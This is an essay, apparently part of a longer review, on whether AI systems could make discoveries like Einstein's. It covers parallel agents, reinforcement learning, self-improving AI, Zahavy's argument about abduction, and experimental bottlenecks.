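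Computers improved slowly at chess. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack played in human tournaments at the level of a modest club player, and it took another thirty years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion. Recent progress in mathematics has been much faster. Amodei recalled that AI had struggled with elementary-school arithmetic three years before it began to make progress on unsolved problems. How quickly machines go from ordinary to the best human performance evidently depends on the skill and on how people build the machines.

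People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is good evidence for something like a single scale among people. Psychologists call this pattern the general factor, *g*. But *g* describes how people differ from one another, and machines needn't differ from people in the same way. Amodei told Patel that models had progressed from a smart high-school student to a smart college student and then to the beginnings of doctoral work, with coding further ahead. Doctoral students also remember what they learned last week, but Hassabis has said that current AI has a "goldfish brain", because what it looks up in one session doesn't change the model and is gone afterwards.

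The forecasters put limited weight on a single scale of intelligence. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that machine intelligence is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". He adds that a machine could be very useful or very dangerous by exceeding people at enough things, even if not at everything. For science, it matters a great deal which abilities machines still lack. A machine could far exceed Einstein in calculation and in knowledge of the literature and still lack whatever led him to take a puzzle about gravity seriously.

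Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They think that intelligence has many dimensions and that human intelligence is already a property of groups. Einstein's case gives them some support, since he relied on a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed and on his friend Marcel Grossmann to show him how to use it.

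Yudkowsky's picture also leaves open why Einstein's physics was so much better if his brain was barely better than average. Small gains in ability may have enormous effects on discovery, which would support the forecasters. Or his success may have depended largely on his choice of problem, his persistence and his timing, in which case a machine that was only a little more intelligent might not discover much.

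### Copies and speed

If anyone built a machine with Einstein's ability, there could be as many equally able copies as the available chips could run. Nobody can copy Einstein himself, and training more physicists isn't a good substitute. Smith cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of research in the United States lowered researchers' average ability by 37 to 53 per cent, because the newcomers were less able than those who would have become researchers anyway.

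The amounts of work involved are already large. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If one agent-hour equals one human hour, and a person works 2,000 hours a year, this comes to:

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

880,000 ÷ 2,000 = 440 working years

If each agent worked ten times as fast as a person and ran day and night, a hundred agents would do about 4,400 years of human work in a year, and a million would do about 44 million. That is close to the scale of Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses.

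But 440 years of work might not contain a single idea better than one a good physicist would have in a month. Extra agents help when a job divides into parts, but not when every agent misses the key idea.

Statistics gives a more exact version of this for a problem where each agent makes a separate attempt and a checker keeps the best. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, assume that the scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is then roughly

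μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The second term grows very slowly. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 adds about 1.3 standard deviations, and going to a million adds only about one more. Likewise, the tallest of 10,000 men will typically be only about nine centimetres taller than the tallest of 100.

Wang and colleagues tested a fairly small language model on 12 long tasks, each with an automatic scorer. Fifty separate agents achieved between 81 and 100 per cent of the improvement that 100 agents did. On the one task where the researchers tested longer sessions, doubling an agent's time from 6 hours to 12 also made little difference, raising its average score from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. Running the same agent twice as fast would presumably have helped about as little.

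The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that copies of the same model share training data and tools, and so tend to make the same errors. If the scores of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the second term in the formula is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the benefit of more copies.

Agents that work together can do better than the formula for separate attempts suggests. On the same task, a team of ten that shared notes scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1. The difference was larger when the task was to write a difficult piece of mathematics in a form a computer could check. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 on that task, and the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. This fits the view of Evans and colleagues that earlier leaps in intelligence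 came from new ways of organising minds, such as language and writing. But on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

Having many more researchers should help a lot with discoveries that depend on noticing a new use for something already known. CRISPR, now a method of editing genes, began as part of the immune system of bacteria. According to Amodei, scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. He thinks biology gets about one discovery of this importance a year, and that with many more talented, creative researchers it could get ten or more. A million machines reading the literature without tiring might well notice such opportunities sooner. They would be less help with a discovery that required a concept missing from everything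 they had read.

### Answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning is the main reason to expect machines to surpass their human teachers. A model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely, without anyone having to show the model how to succeed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

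Amodei told Patel that language models show a similar steady improvement on mathematics contests and many other tasks. Their scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. The trend is reliable, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the training time by the same factor. If going from 50 to 60 per cent takes ten times as much training, going from 60 to 70 takes ten times as much again.

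For much of science, a checker exists or someone could build one. Lean can check a proof, and a laboratory can compare a predicted protein shape with the real one. A new theoretical framework is much harder to score. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers didn't confirm its prediction about the bending of starlight until 1919. Even then, passing one test didn't show how fruitful the theory would be. Experiments eventually expose bad theories, but reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts, and there have been few theories like relativity to learn from.

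The forecasters know about this difficulty. Pachocki writes that current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. Amodei said that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over substantially to others. Patel countered, suggesting that if models generalised as people do, it would matter less whether a task had a checkable answer. Amodei replied that skills might carry over only partially. He called this his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" and gave a discovery like CRISPR as one example.

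That doubt is a small part of his forecast, but it matters a lot for the comparison with Einstein, because Amodei is least certain about the kind of work for which we remember great scientists. He is nearly certain about programming, where a computer can test the result. He may well be right that skills carry over, but a better contest score doesn't test that claim.

### AI that improves AI

If today's models lack something that Einstein had, better models might have it. The forecasters draw on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion here, and they think an early version has started. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on its successors. He thought one generation of AI might build the next by itself within one or two years. Pachocki strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into "recursive self-improvement",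 in which AI systems build better AI systems.

AI research should suit machines unusually well. Most of it happens on computers, so many copies of an AI system can work on it at once. Researchers can also score many of the results automatically and use those scores to train the system through reinforcement learning.

The pace would depend on the parts of the work that machines can't yet do. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and the company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. Computing power is another limit, since large experiments need it however clever their designers are.

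More agents don't automatically help here either. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that running four agents in parallel improved results on three of four tasks but brought no gain on the fourth, which was automated AI research. This is only one small experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that a thousand automated researchers would make progress a thousand times faster.

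Amodei's forecast of a country of geniuses does not depend on the explosion of self-improvement that Good described. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that AI would probably help to create more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine. He expected greater intelligence to bring diminishing returns as other factors, such as the speed of experiments, limited progress.

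A further difficulty arises if today's models lack judgment about which new ideas are worth pursuing. AI researchers, human or machine, improve a system by changing it and measuring whether it got better. They can measure whether a new model writes faster code, but they have no good measure of whether it would have recognised the importance of relativity. The model might still acquire that judgment as a side effect of other improvements. Amodei remembers giving an early language model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it work out the pattern, though nobody had trained it on that task. It isn't absurd to hope that scientific judgment will appear in the same way, but recognising the importance of general relativity is much harder than finding a pattern in house prices.

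## The case that machines lack the creative step behind new theories

A much-discussed argument against the forecasters comes from Google DeepMind, whose head expects AGI within a few years. In January 2026 Zahavy argued that current language models, given only what Einstein knew, could not have invented general relativity because they are "structurally incapable" of the step that began the theory.

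### Einstein's diagram

Einstein sketched that step in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, and Celik and Al-Hashimi explain the sketch in *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026). At the bottom is experience, meaning observations and measurements. At the top are axioms, the basic principles of a theory. Lines run down from the axioms to particular statements that follow from them by logic, and from those statements to experience, where someone can check them. Another line runs from experience up to the axioms, but Einstein thought that no logical path leads that way and that people get there by an intuitive jump.

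Special relativity, his 1905 theory, illustrates this well. Its two axioms are that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving at a steady velocity. A student who accepts both can prove with school algebra that a moving clock runs slow. But the algebra gives no reason to start from those axioms, and the one about light seems absurd, since we expect anything we chase to recede from us more slowly.

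Zahavy matches the parts of the sketch to the three types of inference. He thinks language models have mastered induction, because they learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, and are quickly mastering deduction, since several systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. He thinks a model given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity and then calculate Mercury's orbit. It might even detect that Newton's physics conflicts with Maxwell's theory of light, much as it detects a bug in a program, but in his view it could not supply the new axioms that resolve the conflict.

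Zahavy's January paper denied that language models were capable of abduction in general. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that they can pick the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms, but still denies that they can perform "manipulative abduction". The philosopher Lorenzo Magnani uses this term for forming hypotheses by working with a physical or imagined model, and Zahavy applies it to inventing a cause that nobody yet has words for.

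### How Einstein found general relativity

In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein could not fit gravity into the theory. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Then he realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, which he called the happiest thought of his life. Everything near the falling person falls at the same rate, so a dropped hammer would float alongside. In a closed box that accelerates through empty space, the floor rises to meet anything you let go of, as if it had fallen. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small box could distinguish acceleration from gravity. This equivalence principle has consequences that Newton's theory lacks. A beam of light crossing the accelerating box would seem to curve downwards, so gravity must bend light too.

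No failed prediction had forced Einstein to this idea. Newton's theory relies on the strange coincidence that the mass that makes a body hard to push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Newton confirmed this to one part in a thousand with pendulums, and Loránd Eötvös later did so to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which slowly turns as a whole. Newton's theory explained all but 43 arcseconds of this turning per century, about a hundredth of a degree, and astronomers could attribute the rest to a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. Zahavy argues that machine learning works by reducing errors. A system trained to predict the planets would have found almost no error to reduce, and nothing to push it towards a new idea of space and time.

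The path from the 1907 idea to a theory was long. In 1912 Einstein turned to the mathematics of curved spaces, with Grossmann's help. By 1913 they had a list of requirements that a theory of gravity should meet, and had come very close to the right equations. One requirement was that weak, unchanging gravity should reproduce Newton's law. They concluded, wrongly, that their best candidate failed this test, because they had a mistaken idea of what space would be like in such a field. They published a much clumsier set of equations instead. Einstein defended these for two years, then gave them up in 1915 and sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. The last, on 25 November, contained the final equations:

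R<sub>ik</sub> − ½ g<sub>ik</sub> R = −κ T<sub>ik</sub>

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it.

Zahavy counts most of Einstein's work between 1913 and 1915 as deduction, and thinks a machine could have caught the mistake by testing different combinations of assumptions. In his view, a machine might have saved Einstein two years, but could not have taken the creative step that began the work.

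Mercury mattered more than this account suggests. Einstein wrote to a friend in December 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain its orbit. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated that the clumsy equations accounted for only 18 of the orbit's 43 unexplained arcseconds per century, and this failure later helped turn him against them. So Einstein had a tiny error to learn from, but it didn't give him the equivalence principle.

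### Discovery as compression

Zahavy argues mainly against a theory of creativity that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out in 2008. Schmidhuber treats discovery as compression, the search for a short program that reproduces a long list of observations. For instance, one law and a few starting values can replace thousands of recorded positions of a planet. On this theory, a scientist's pleasure in discovery is the rate at which the world gets simpler to describe.

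One standard way to make this exact is to add two lengths:

total length = length of the theory + length of the data once the theory is known

The second term covers whatever the theory fails to predict. It was already very small with Newton's theory, so a new theory could reduce it only slightly. The first term would grow, because curved geometry takes more mathematics to state than Newton's law does. An extra planet would add only a line or two. Zahavy therefore expects a machine built to compress data to propose Vulcan, as the astronomers did.

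A defender of Schmidhuber can answer that Einstein shortened the theory itself. Newton needed two kinds of mass and a statement that they are always equal, while Einstein needed only one. Zahavy answers that this simplicity was visible only afterwards, since Einstein had to work through more complicated equations to reach it. That is a good objection to a machine that accepts a change only if it immediately shortens the description. But a search program can also accept changes that make things worse at first, as chess programs do when they give up a queen because they calculate that doing so will win the game. Zahavy has shown that compression is a poor guide during the search, which leaves open whether it correctly describes what Einstein was looking for.

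### Excellent students

Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* (2025) argues that the weakness comes from how companies train and test their models. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was responding to Amodei's essay. He had always been a top student, but was shocked to find during his doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher. He could guess what an examiner wanted, but he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are producing the same sort of mind. They grade models on difficult questions with known answers and reward them for being helpful and agreeable, so he expects "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than the geniuses Amodei expects. Wolf argues that science needs someone who asks whether everybody else is wrong, as Copernicus did about the Sun and the Earth.

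Wolf's history is a little unfair to good students. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the polytechnic in Zurich, but Einstein was sixteen, about two years younger than usual, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Still, a person can clearly be good at schoolwork without being good at original research, as Wolf's own career suggests.

Wolf and Amodei both use CRISPR as an example. Amodei thinks its use was overlooked and that more researchers would have found it sooner, while Wolf thinks finding it took the sort of thinking that goes beyond what anyone has written down. One test would be how often machines find such uses. Wolf also wrote that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but that is no longer true. Shalyt and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős by combining techniques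 from two fields of mathematics.

The best-known evidence that machines can break with received opinion is "move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Commentators took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The program had estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. Shalyt and colleagues count the move as evidence that machine creativity has no fundamental limit. Wolf calls it a top student's answer to a question that the rules of Go had already set. He says a breakthrough on Einstein's level would be more like inventing Go, and later explained that the scientific equivalent is asking truly original questions (Fortune, 2025).

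Wolf is right that move 37 answered a question set by others, but it is also evidence against the idea that machines must keep to what people teach them. AlphaGo began by learning to imitate human players, and departed from their play once its training rewarded winning. Wolf expects no revolutions until someone finds a way to reward models for questioning what they learned in training. Such a reward is hard to define because, while a game of Go has a winner, most attempts to overturn accepted physics are wrong. A model that contradicted every textbook would be worse than one that always agreed.

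Great scientists have often kept to an unpopular idea for years because they were convinced of something the data didn't show. Zahavy mentions Kepler's almost religious belief that the Sun must be at the centre. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, adds Michael Faraday, whose Christian faith in an orderly creation led him to expect that separate forces were connected. Shalyt and colleagues think present training works against such persistence, since it teaches models to notice when a field disagrees with them and move towards the consensus. They want systems that can hold an outlying view long enough to gather evidence about it. Such persistence seems achievable, because a company could give each of a thousand copies of a model a different belief to hold to and let them work for months, though somebody would then have to decide which results deserved attention.

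### Physics in reverse

Shalyt and colleagues also argue that AI for physics has developed in the opposite order to physics itself. People first predicted eclipses from recurring cycles, then found laws such as Kepler's, and then developed whole frameworks. AI started by searching for laws. BACON, a 1977 program, and successors such as Eureqa looked for equations that fitted tables of measurements. The most celebrated recent systems mainly make predictions. DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, learns from past weather to make forecasts without using the equations that describe how air moves.

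This would matter for new theories because when a theory's prediction fails, physicists can ask which of its assumptions to give up, and a revolution in Kuhn's sense can start that way. If a neural network contains no stated assumptions, its builders have none to give up when its prediction fails, so they just train it again.

Good prediction doesn't guarantee that a system has found the underlying law. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but it failed to apply Newton's mechanics when they adapted it to calculate the forces. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the same team's tests on a range of simulated systems. The networks realistically modeled the simplest systems, but this ability declined quickly as the systems became more complex.

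The claim about history is weaker than the claim about prediction. Shalyt and colleagues admit that Kepler thought he was explaining the planets' motion, not just describing it, and that the reversal reflects what researchers have chosen to build. Researchers put effort into accurate forecasts because they are useful straight away. The 2026 results on how particles scatter, which are on Shalyt and colleagues' own list of AI discoveries, are exceptions to the trend because they return to laws. Since the trend reflects where most of the effort has gone, it is little evidence of what a system built to look for principles would achieve.

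### The preparation for relativity

How hard the jump is for a machine depends partly on how far Einstein had to jump, and for special relativity historians have shortened the distance a good deal. Physicists of the late nineteenth century thought that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. The Earth had to be moving through it, yet careful experiments, above all one by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887, found no sign of that motion. In 1895 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained part of the puzzle by giving moving systems a "local time". By 1904 he had a general formula. Apart from a scale factor that he left open, it was equivalent to

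t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and position measured at rest in the ether, v is the speed of the moving system, and c is the speed of light. Einstein's 1905 paper contains the same formula for time.

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had supplied much of the interpretation. In 1898 he argued that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on a rule for setting clocks, such as exchanging light signals. In 1900 he showed that moving observers who followed this rule would read Lorentz's local time on their clocks. In 1904 he stated the principle of relativity in a public lecture. Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, therefore describes Einstein's 1905 paper as a powerful reformulation of problems others had already posed. He also notes that a review journal in the university library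 in Bern, where Einstein lived, summarised Lorentz's 1904 paper early in 1905. Some historians infer that Einstein must have seen the summary, since he wrote reviews for the same journal.

Einstein also had plenty of conflicts between theory and experiment to learn from, which Weinstein (2025) traces in *From Drag to Invariance*. For a time Einstein tried the idea that the speed of light depends on the motion of its source, but he gave it up partly because it contradicted Hippolyte Fizeau's measurements of light in flowing water. Weinstein concludes that experiment largely forced Einstein to the 1905 theory. If so, special relativity is a poor example of a theory developed without data.

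But Lorentz and Poincaré each kept a "true time" that belonged to the ether and treated the time of moving observers as secondary. Einstein dropped the distinction and derived the formula from his two axioms without any ether. A machine trained on the physics of 1904 would have had the formula but not this last step. The step takes only a sentence to write, yet it was hard enough that two of the best minds in Europe didn't take it, even with all the pieces available to them.

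Zahavy can accept all this, since his case rests on general relativity, but that theory had some preparation too. Once physicists had accepted special relativity, it was clear that Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly, needed replacing. Poincaré suggested in 1905 that gravity travels at the speed of light, and by 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a consistent theory of gravity that fitted special relativity. It predicted no bending of starlight, so the 1919 observations would have ruled it out. Without Einstein, physicists would probably have found some replacement for Newton's theory, and might have corrected it step by step until it resembled general relativity. The equivalence principle was Einstein's own, and it is Zahavy's best example of a jump.

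### Whether the jump needs a body

Zahavy argues that Einstein took the creative step through "embodied simulation", by imagining what a falling person would feel. Language models have never felt anything, he argues, so they manipulate the words of physics without access to what the words refer to. His remedy is a world model, a program that simulates an environment an AI can act in. He thinks video generators aren't enough, since they show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in videos. DeepMind's Genie lets an agent intervene in a simulated scene, and Zahavy hopes a physically accurate successor would let an agent cut the cable of the lift in Einstein's thought experiment and see what happens.

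If he is right about Einstein, a language model can't make the jump the way Einstein did. To show that it can't make the jump at all, he also needs the premise that there is no other way. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, calls this premise the Embodiment Necessity Thesis and rejects it. Farmer accepts that bodily experience is one route to a new hypothesis, but thinks a good diagram or a change of notation can be another, because it can reveal a structure that was hard to see before.

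Planck's discovery supports Farmer. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Planck did not need to imagine any sensations to arrive at his units of energy, E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a new constant of nature. Some of their history is doubtful, because they say that there was no data to compress and that a prediction of infinite energy drove Planck to the idea, whereas he started from a formula that already fitted the measurements. But he found the units through mathematics, by counting the ways to share energy among many small oscillators.

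Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations for general relativity without any falling observers, as Yong Zheng-Xin notes in a reply to Zahavy that Balani and Panda report. Feynman assumed that a particular type of massless particle, the graviton, carries gravity, and worked out mostly by deduction what a consistent theory of it would look like. He used quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1907, so Einstein could not have done the same. But Feynman's derivation shows that the equations don't have to come from a feeling of weightlessness.

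The lift itself is a problem for Zahavy's account. Suppose an agent cuts the cable in a simulator and lets go of an apple. The apple floats, but this already follows from the old law that all bodies fall at the same rate, so a language model could have deduced it. Einstein's bold claim was that light obeys the same rule. In a lift three metres wide, light needs a hundred-millionth of a second to cross, and in that time it would fall by

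½ × 9.8 × (10⁻⁸)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

That is less than the width of a proton. Nobody has ever felt or seen light bend by so little in a lift, and a simulator trained on video would not contain it. A simulator programmed with older physics would show light behaving as its programmers believed it did. So the part of the equivalence principle that went beyond known physics must have come from Einstein's decision to extend to all of physics a rule that people knew only for falling objects, not from bodily sensation. The image of the falling man may well have prompted that decision, and Einstein did say that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. But a world model would give a machine only the image, and the machine would still have to decide to extend the rule.

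### Incapable, or not yet shown

Farmer describes one case in which he thinks a model did make a creative step. He gave it a figure from research on the lasting traces that gravitational waves leave behind. The model proposed that the mathematics in the figure was the same as that used by astronomers to map unseen mass from the distorted images of galaxies, and then checked that it was. Farmer calls this "identity abduction", the inference that two apparently different structures are one. He presents it as a possible counterexample to the claim that models cannot make such a step, and does not claim that they do so reliably. Einstein's equivalence principle also identified two things that people had thought different, but it changed the physics of both, while the model connected two pieces of mathematics that already worked.

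Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one part of the jump on its own, the ability to abandon an obvious answer when the facts exclude it. In their simplest puzzle, a hidden set sits between two sets with one member each, and the natural guess is that it has one too. But the hidden set can have up to three members, and a certain operation rearranges them. Doing the operation twice puts everything back, and it never moves the member linked to the outer sets. The hidden set must then have exactly three members, one that stays still and two that trade places.

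Shi and colleagues gave puzzles of this general type to fourteen models, which fell back on an excluded default only once in 13,300 answers. Three of the models solved 159 of the 162 main trials between them. A general inability to let go of a default is therefore not what holds models back. But the researchers supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, and they say that the full jump remains untested. Einstein had to choose his own constraints. His list of 1913 included the equivalence principle and the requirement that the energy of gravity itself produce gravity, and nobody could have told him that these were the right ones.

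All this makes "structurally incapable" too strong, although *Position*, the version of Zahavy's paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, keeps the phrase. His argument gives a reason to expect difficulty, and he can fairly say that no language model has yet produced anything like the equivalence principle. Leslie complains that AI enthusiasts can dismiss any objection by answering "not yet". That complaint is reasonable when they offer no test, but here researchers can test the answer by training historical-cutoff models and seeing what they do with the physics of Einstein's youth.

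The argument is weaker still against agents. Zahavy finds the same gap in two of them. Sakana AI's The AI Scientist recombines known ideas to improve a measured result. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score better, so it needs a way to score them. These descriptions are fair, but agents can do other things. One could propose a set of axioms, derive the consequences, and run a simulation to see whether they reproduce Newton's orbits when gravity is weak, the check that Einstein and Grossmann got wrong.

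An agent can also suffer a loss when it is wrong, and Balani and Panda think this is what language models really lack. They found that the uncertainty in models' answers hardly changed on harder tasks, even as accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent, and they argue that nothing inside a model with fixed weights forces it to abandon a failing rule. They have not tested whether the risk of loss would produce better hypotheses. But an agent whose experiment fails has lost time and materials and must explain the result. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that Zahavy's limit is still disputed now that laboratories have confirmed predictions from Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes hypotheses.

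Zahavy's proposed remedy, an interactive simulator, considerably weakens the case against machines. If a simulator could supply the missing step, then only language models working alone lack it, and engineers are already connecting those models to simulators and laboratories. A laboratory has an advantage over any simulator because it can produce a result that nobody programmed or expected. But it produces results only as fast as its experiments run, and scientists had to wait for an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction about starlight.

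## The case that experiments, not intelligence, limit discovery

Einstein first asked astronomers to look for bent starlight in 1911, and they needed eight years to find it. At the time they could see the effect only during a total eclipse, when stars close to the Sun become visible. Rain spoiled an expedition to Brazil in 1912. A German team set off for the Crimea in July 1914 to observe an eclipse that August, but war broke out first and the Russians arrested them. Although the delay was lucky for Einstein, whose 1911 calculation gave only half the right angle, greater intelligence could not have made the next eclipse come sooner.

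Some people expect most of science to stay like this, with delays that even a machine with better ideas than Einstein's could not avoid.

### What a genius has to wait for

Amodei expects machines to fit a century of biology into a decade, but he also gives one of the clearest lists of what would hold them back. The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to come one after another because each depends on the last. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and ethics limit what researchers may try, especially on patients. Finally, no one can get around physical limits such as the speed of light.

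In a chaotic system, measuring the starting point much more precisely can extend a forecast only slightly. If small errors in the forecast double every day, a thousand times more precision extends it by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A million times more precision extends it by about twenty days.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including two who helped to build the company's Co-Scientist system, also take these limits seriously. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that as the cost of producing hypotheses falls towards zero, the money, equipment and volunteers needed to test them become the scarce resources. A drought-resistant crop designed by a machine still takes at least one growing season to test, and a treatment for a slow disease needs years of follow-up. Better medicine could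 even make trials harder to run, since treatments tailored to small groups of patients leave fewer volunteers for each trial.

Old records can't fully replace new experiments, because they show which things happened together but not which caused which. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in mid-nineteenth-century London. Farr found that low-lying districts suffered most and blamed bad air that collected there, but those districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames. A machine trained on his records might have predicted the next outbreak well, but the records contained nothing about microbes in the water.

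In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects on society to take decades, because inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them all happen at different speeds. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system could not remove them just by improving itself. The history of electricity supports their view. American factories gained little from it for about forty years after the first power stations opened, since they had to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, and laboratories designed for manual work may need rebuilding too.

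In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan accepts that convincing simulations, or skills that carried over from games to open-ended tasks, would be strong evidence against his view. He was discussing how AI systems learn to do practical jobs, but the point about simulations applies equally to biologists who want to replace experiments on mice with computer models.

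### Ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) finds that each researcher achieves less than before. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the number of researchers rose 23-fold while US productivity growth slowed by a little less than half, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in progress per researcher on crop yields, cancer and heart disease.

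This doesn't show that experiments are the cause, since researchers may simply have found the easy ideas first. It also leaves room for a large acceleration. Suppose that growth per researcher continues to fall by 5.1 per cent, its average since the 1930s, with each year's worth of progress at today's speed. Now let research effort suddenly become N times larger and stay there. If Y is the number of ordinary years of progress made since then, progress runs at

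N × e<sup>−0.051Y</sup>

times today's speed. After t years the total is

Y = ln(1 + 0.051 × N × t) / 0.051

A hundredfold increase in effort would produce about 77 years' worth of progress at today's pace in the first ten years, which is close to Amodei's forecast. But most of the gain would come early, because progress would slow from 100 times today's speed to about 16 times after one year and about twice after ten. Doubling the effort would add less than 14 years' worth to that total.

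Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of graduates. Research spending pays for equipment and materials as well as salaries, so a hundredfold increase in the calculation also means a hundred times as many microscopes and mice, whereas Amodei's country of geniuses in a datacentre would supply only the thinking.

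### When only part of the work gets faster

The effect of speeding up only the thinking follows from a formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the work that becomes k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a biologist spends five months of a ten-month project thinking and the other five growing cells. A machine that thinks 100 times faster would cut the thinking to about a day and a half, but the cells would still take five months, so the whole project would go only 1.98 times faster. If thinking made up 80 per cent of the work, the project would go 4.8 times faster. An infinitely fast thinker would raise these figures only to 2 and 5.

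The thinking can get much faster. Gabe Gomes, a chemist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* that his student had complained about software taking half an hour to do a calculation. The same problem had taken Gomes more than a year when he was a graduate student.

Jones (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that a computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet our understanding of economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Jones also considers, as the formula does not, that a laboratory can use the money it saves on thinking to run more experiments. This helps, but a ceiling remains as long as people or instruments must do some of the tasks. He cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, all of which had such bottlenecks.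 Those estimates come from differences between human researchers, so they are only indirect evidence about machines.

The share p varies a great deal between discoveries. Darwin spent five years on the *Beagle* and about twenty more gathering evidence before he published. Einstein already had the facts he needed for general relativity in 1907, when he thought of the falling man. The next eight years went mostly to thinking, which a machine capable of it might have done in days. The bottleneck argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that a machine could quickly invent a theory like general relativity, but much more reason to doubt that it could quickly find out whether the theory is true.

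### Systems that have to run their course

Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, argues for a limit that would remain even if a machine knew all the laws of nature. His standard example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. In rule 30, a cell turns black if its left neighbour is black while the cell itself and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. Otherwise it turns white. The rule is simple, yet a single black cell grows into a pattern so irregular that much of it looks random.

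Wolfram, who develops mathematical software, calls such behaviour computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what the system does after a million steps is to work through them all. The motion of a single planet around the Sun is reducible, because a formula gives its position a thousand years from now without tracing the orbits in between. He thinks science succeeds by finding "pockets" of reducibility like this one. In his view there are infinitely many pockets, but they cannot cover everything, because most complicated systems perform computations as sophisticated as those of any mind or machine that tries to predict them.

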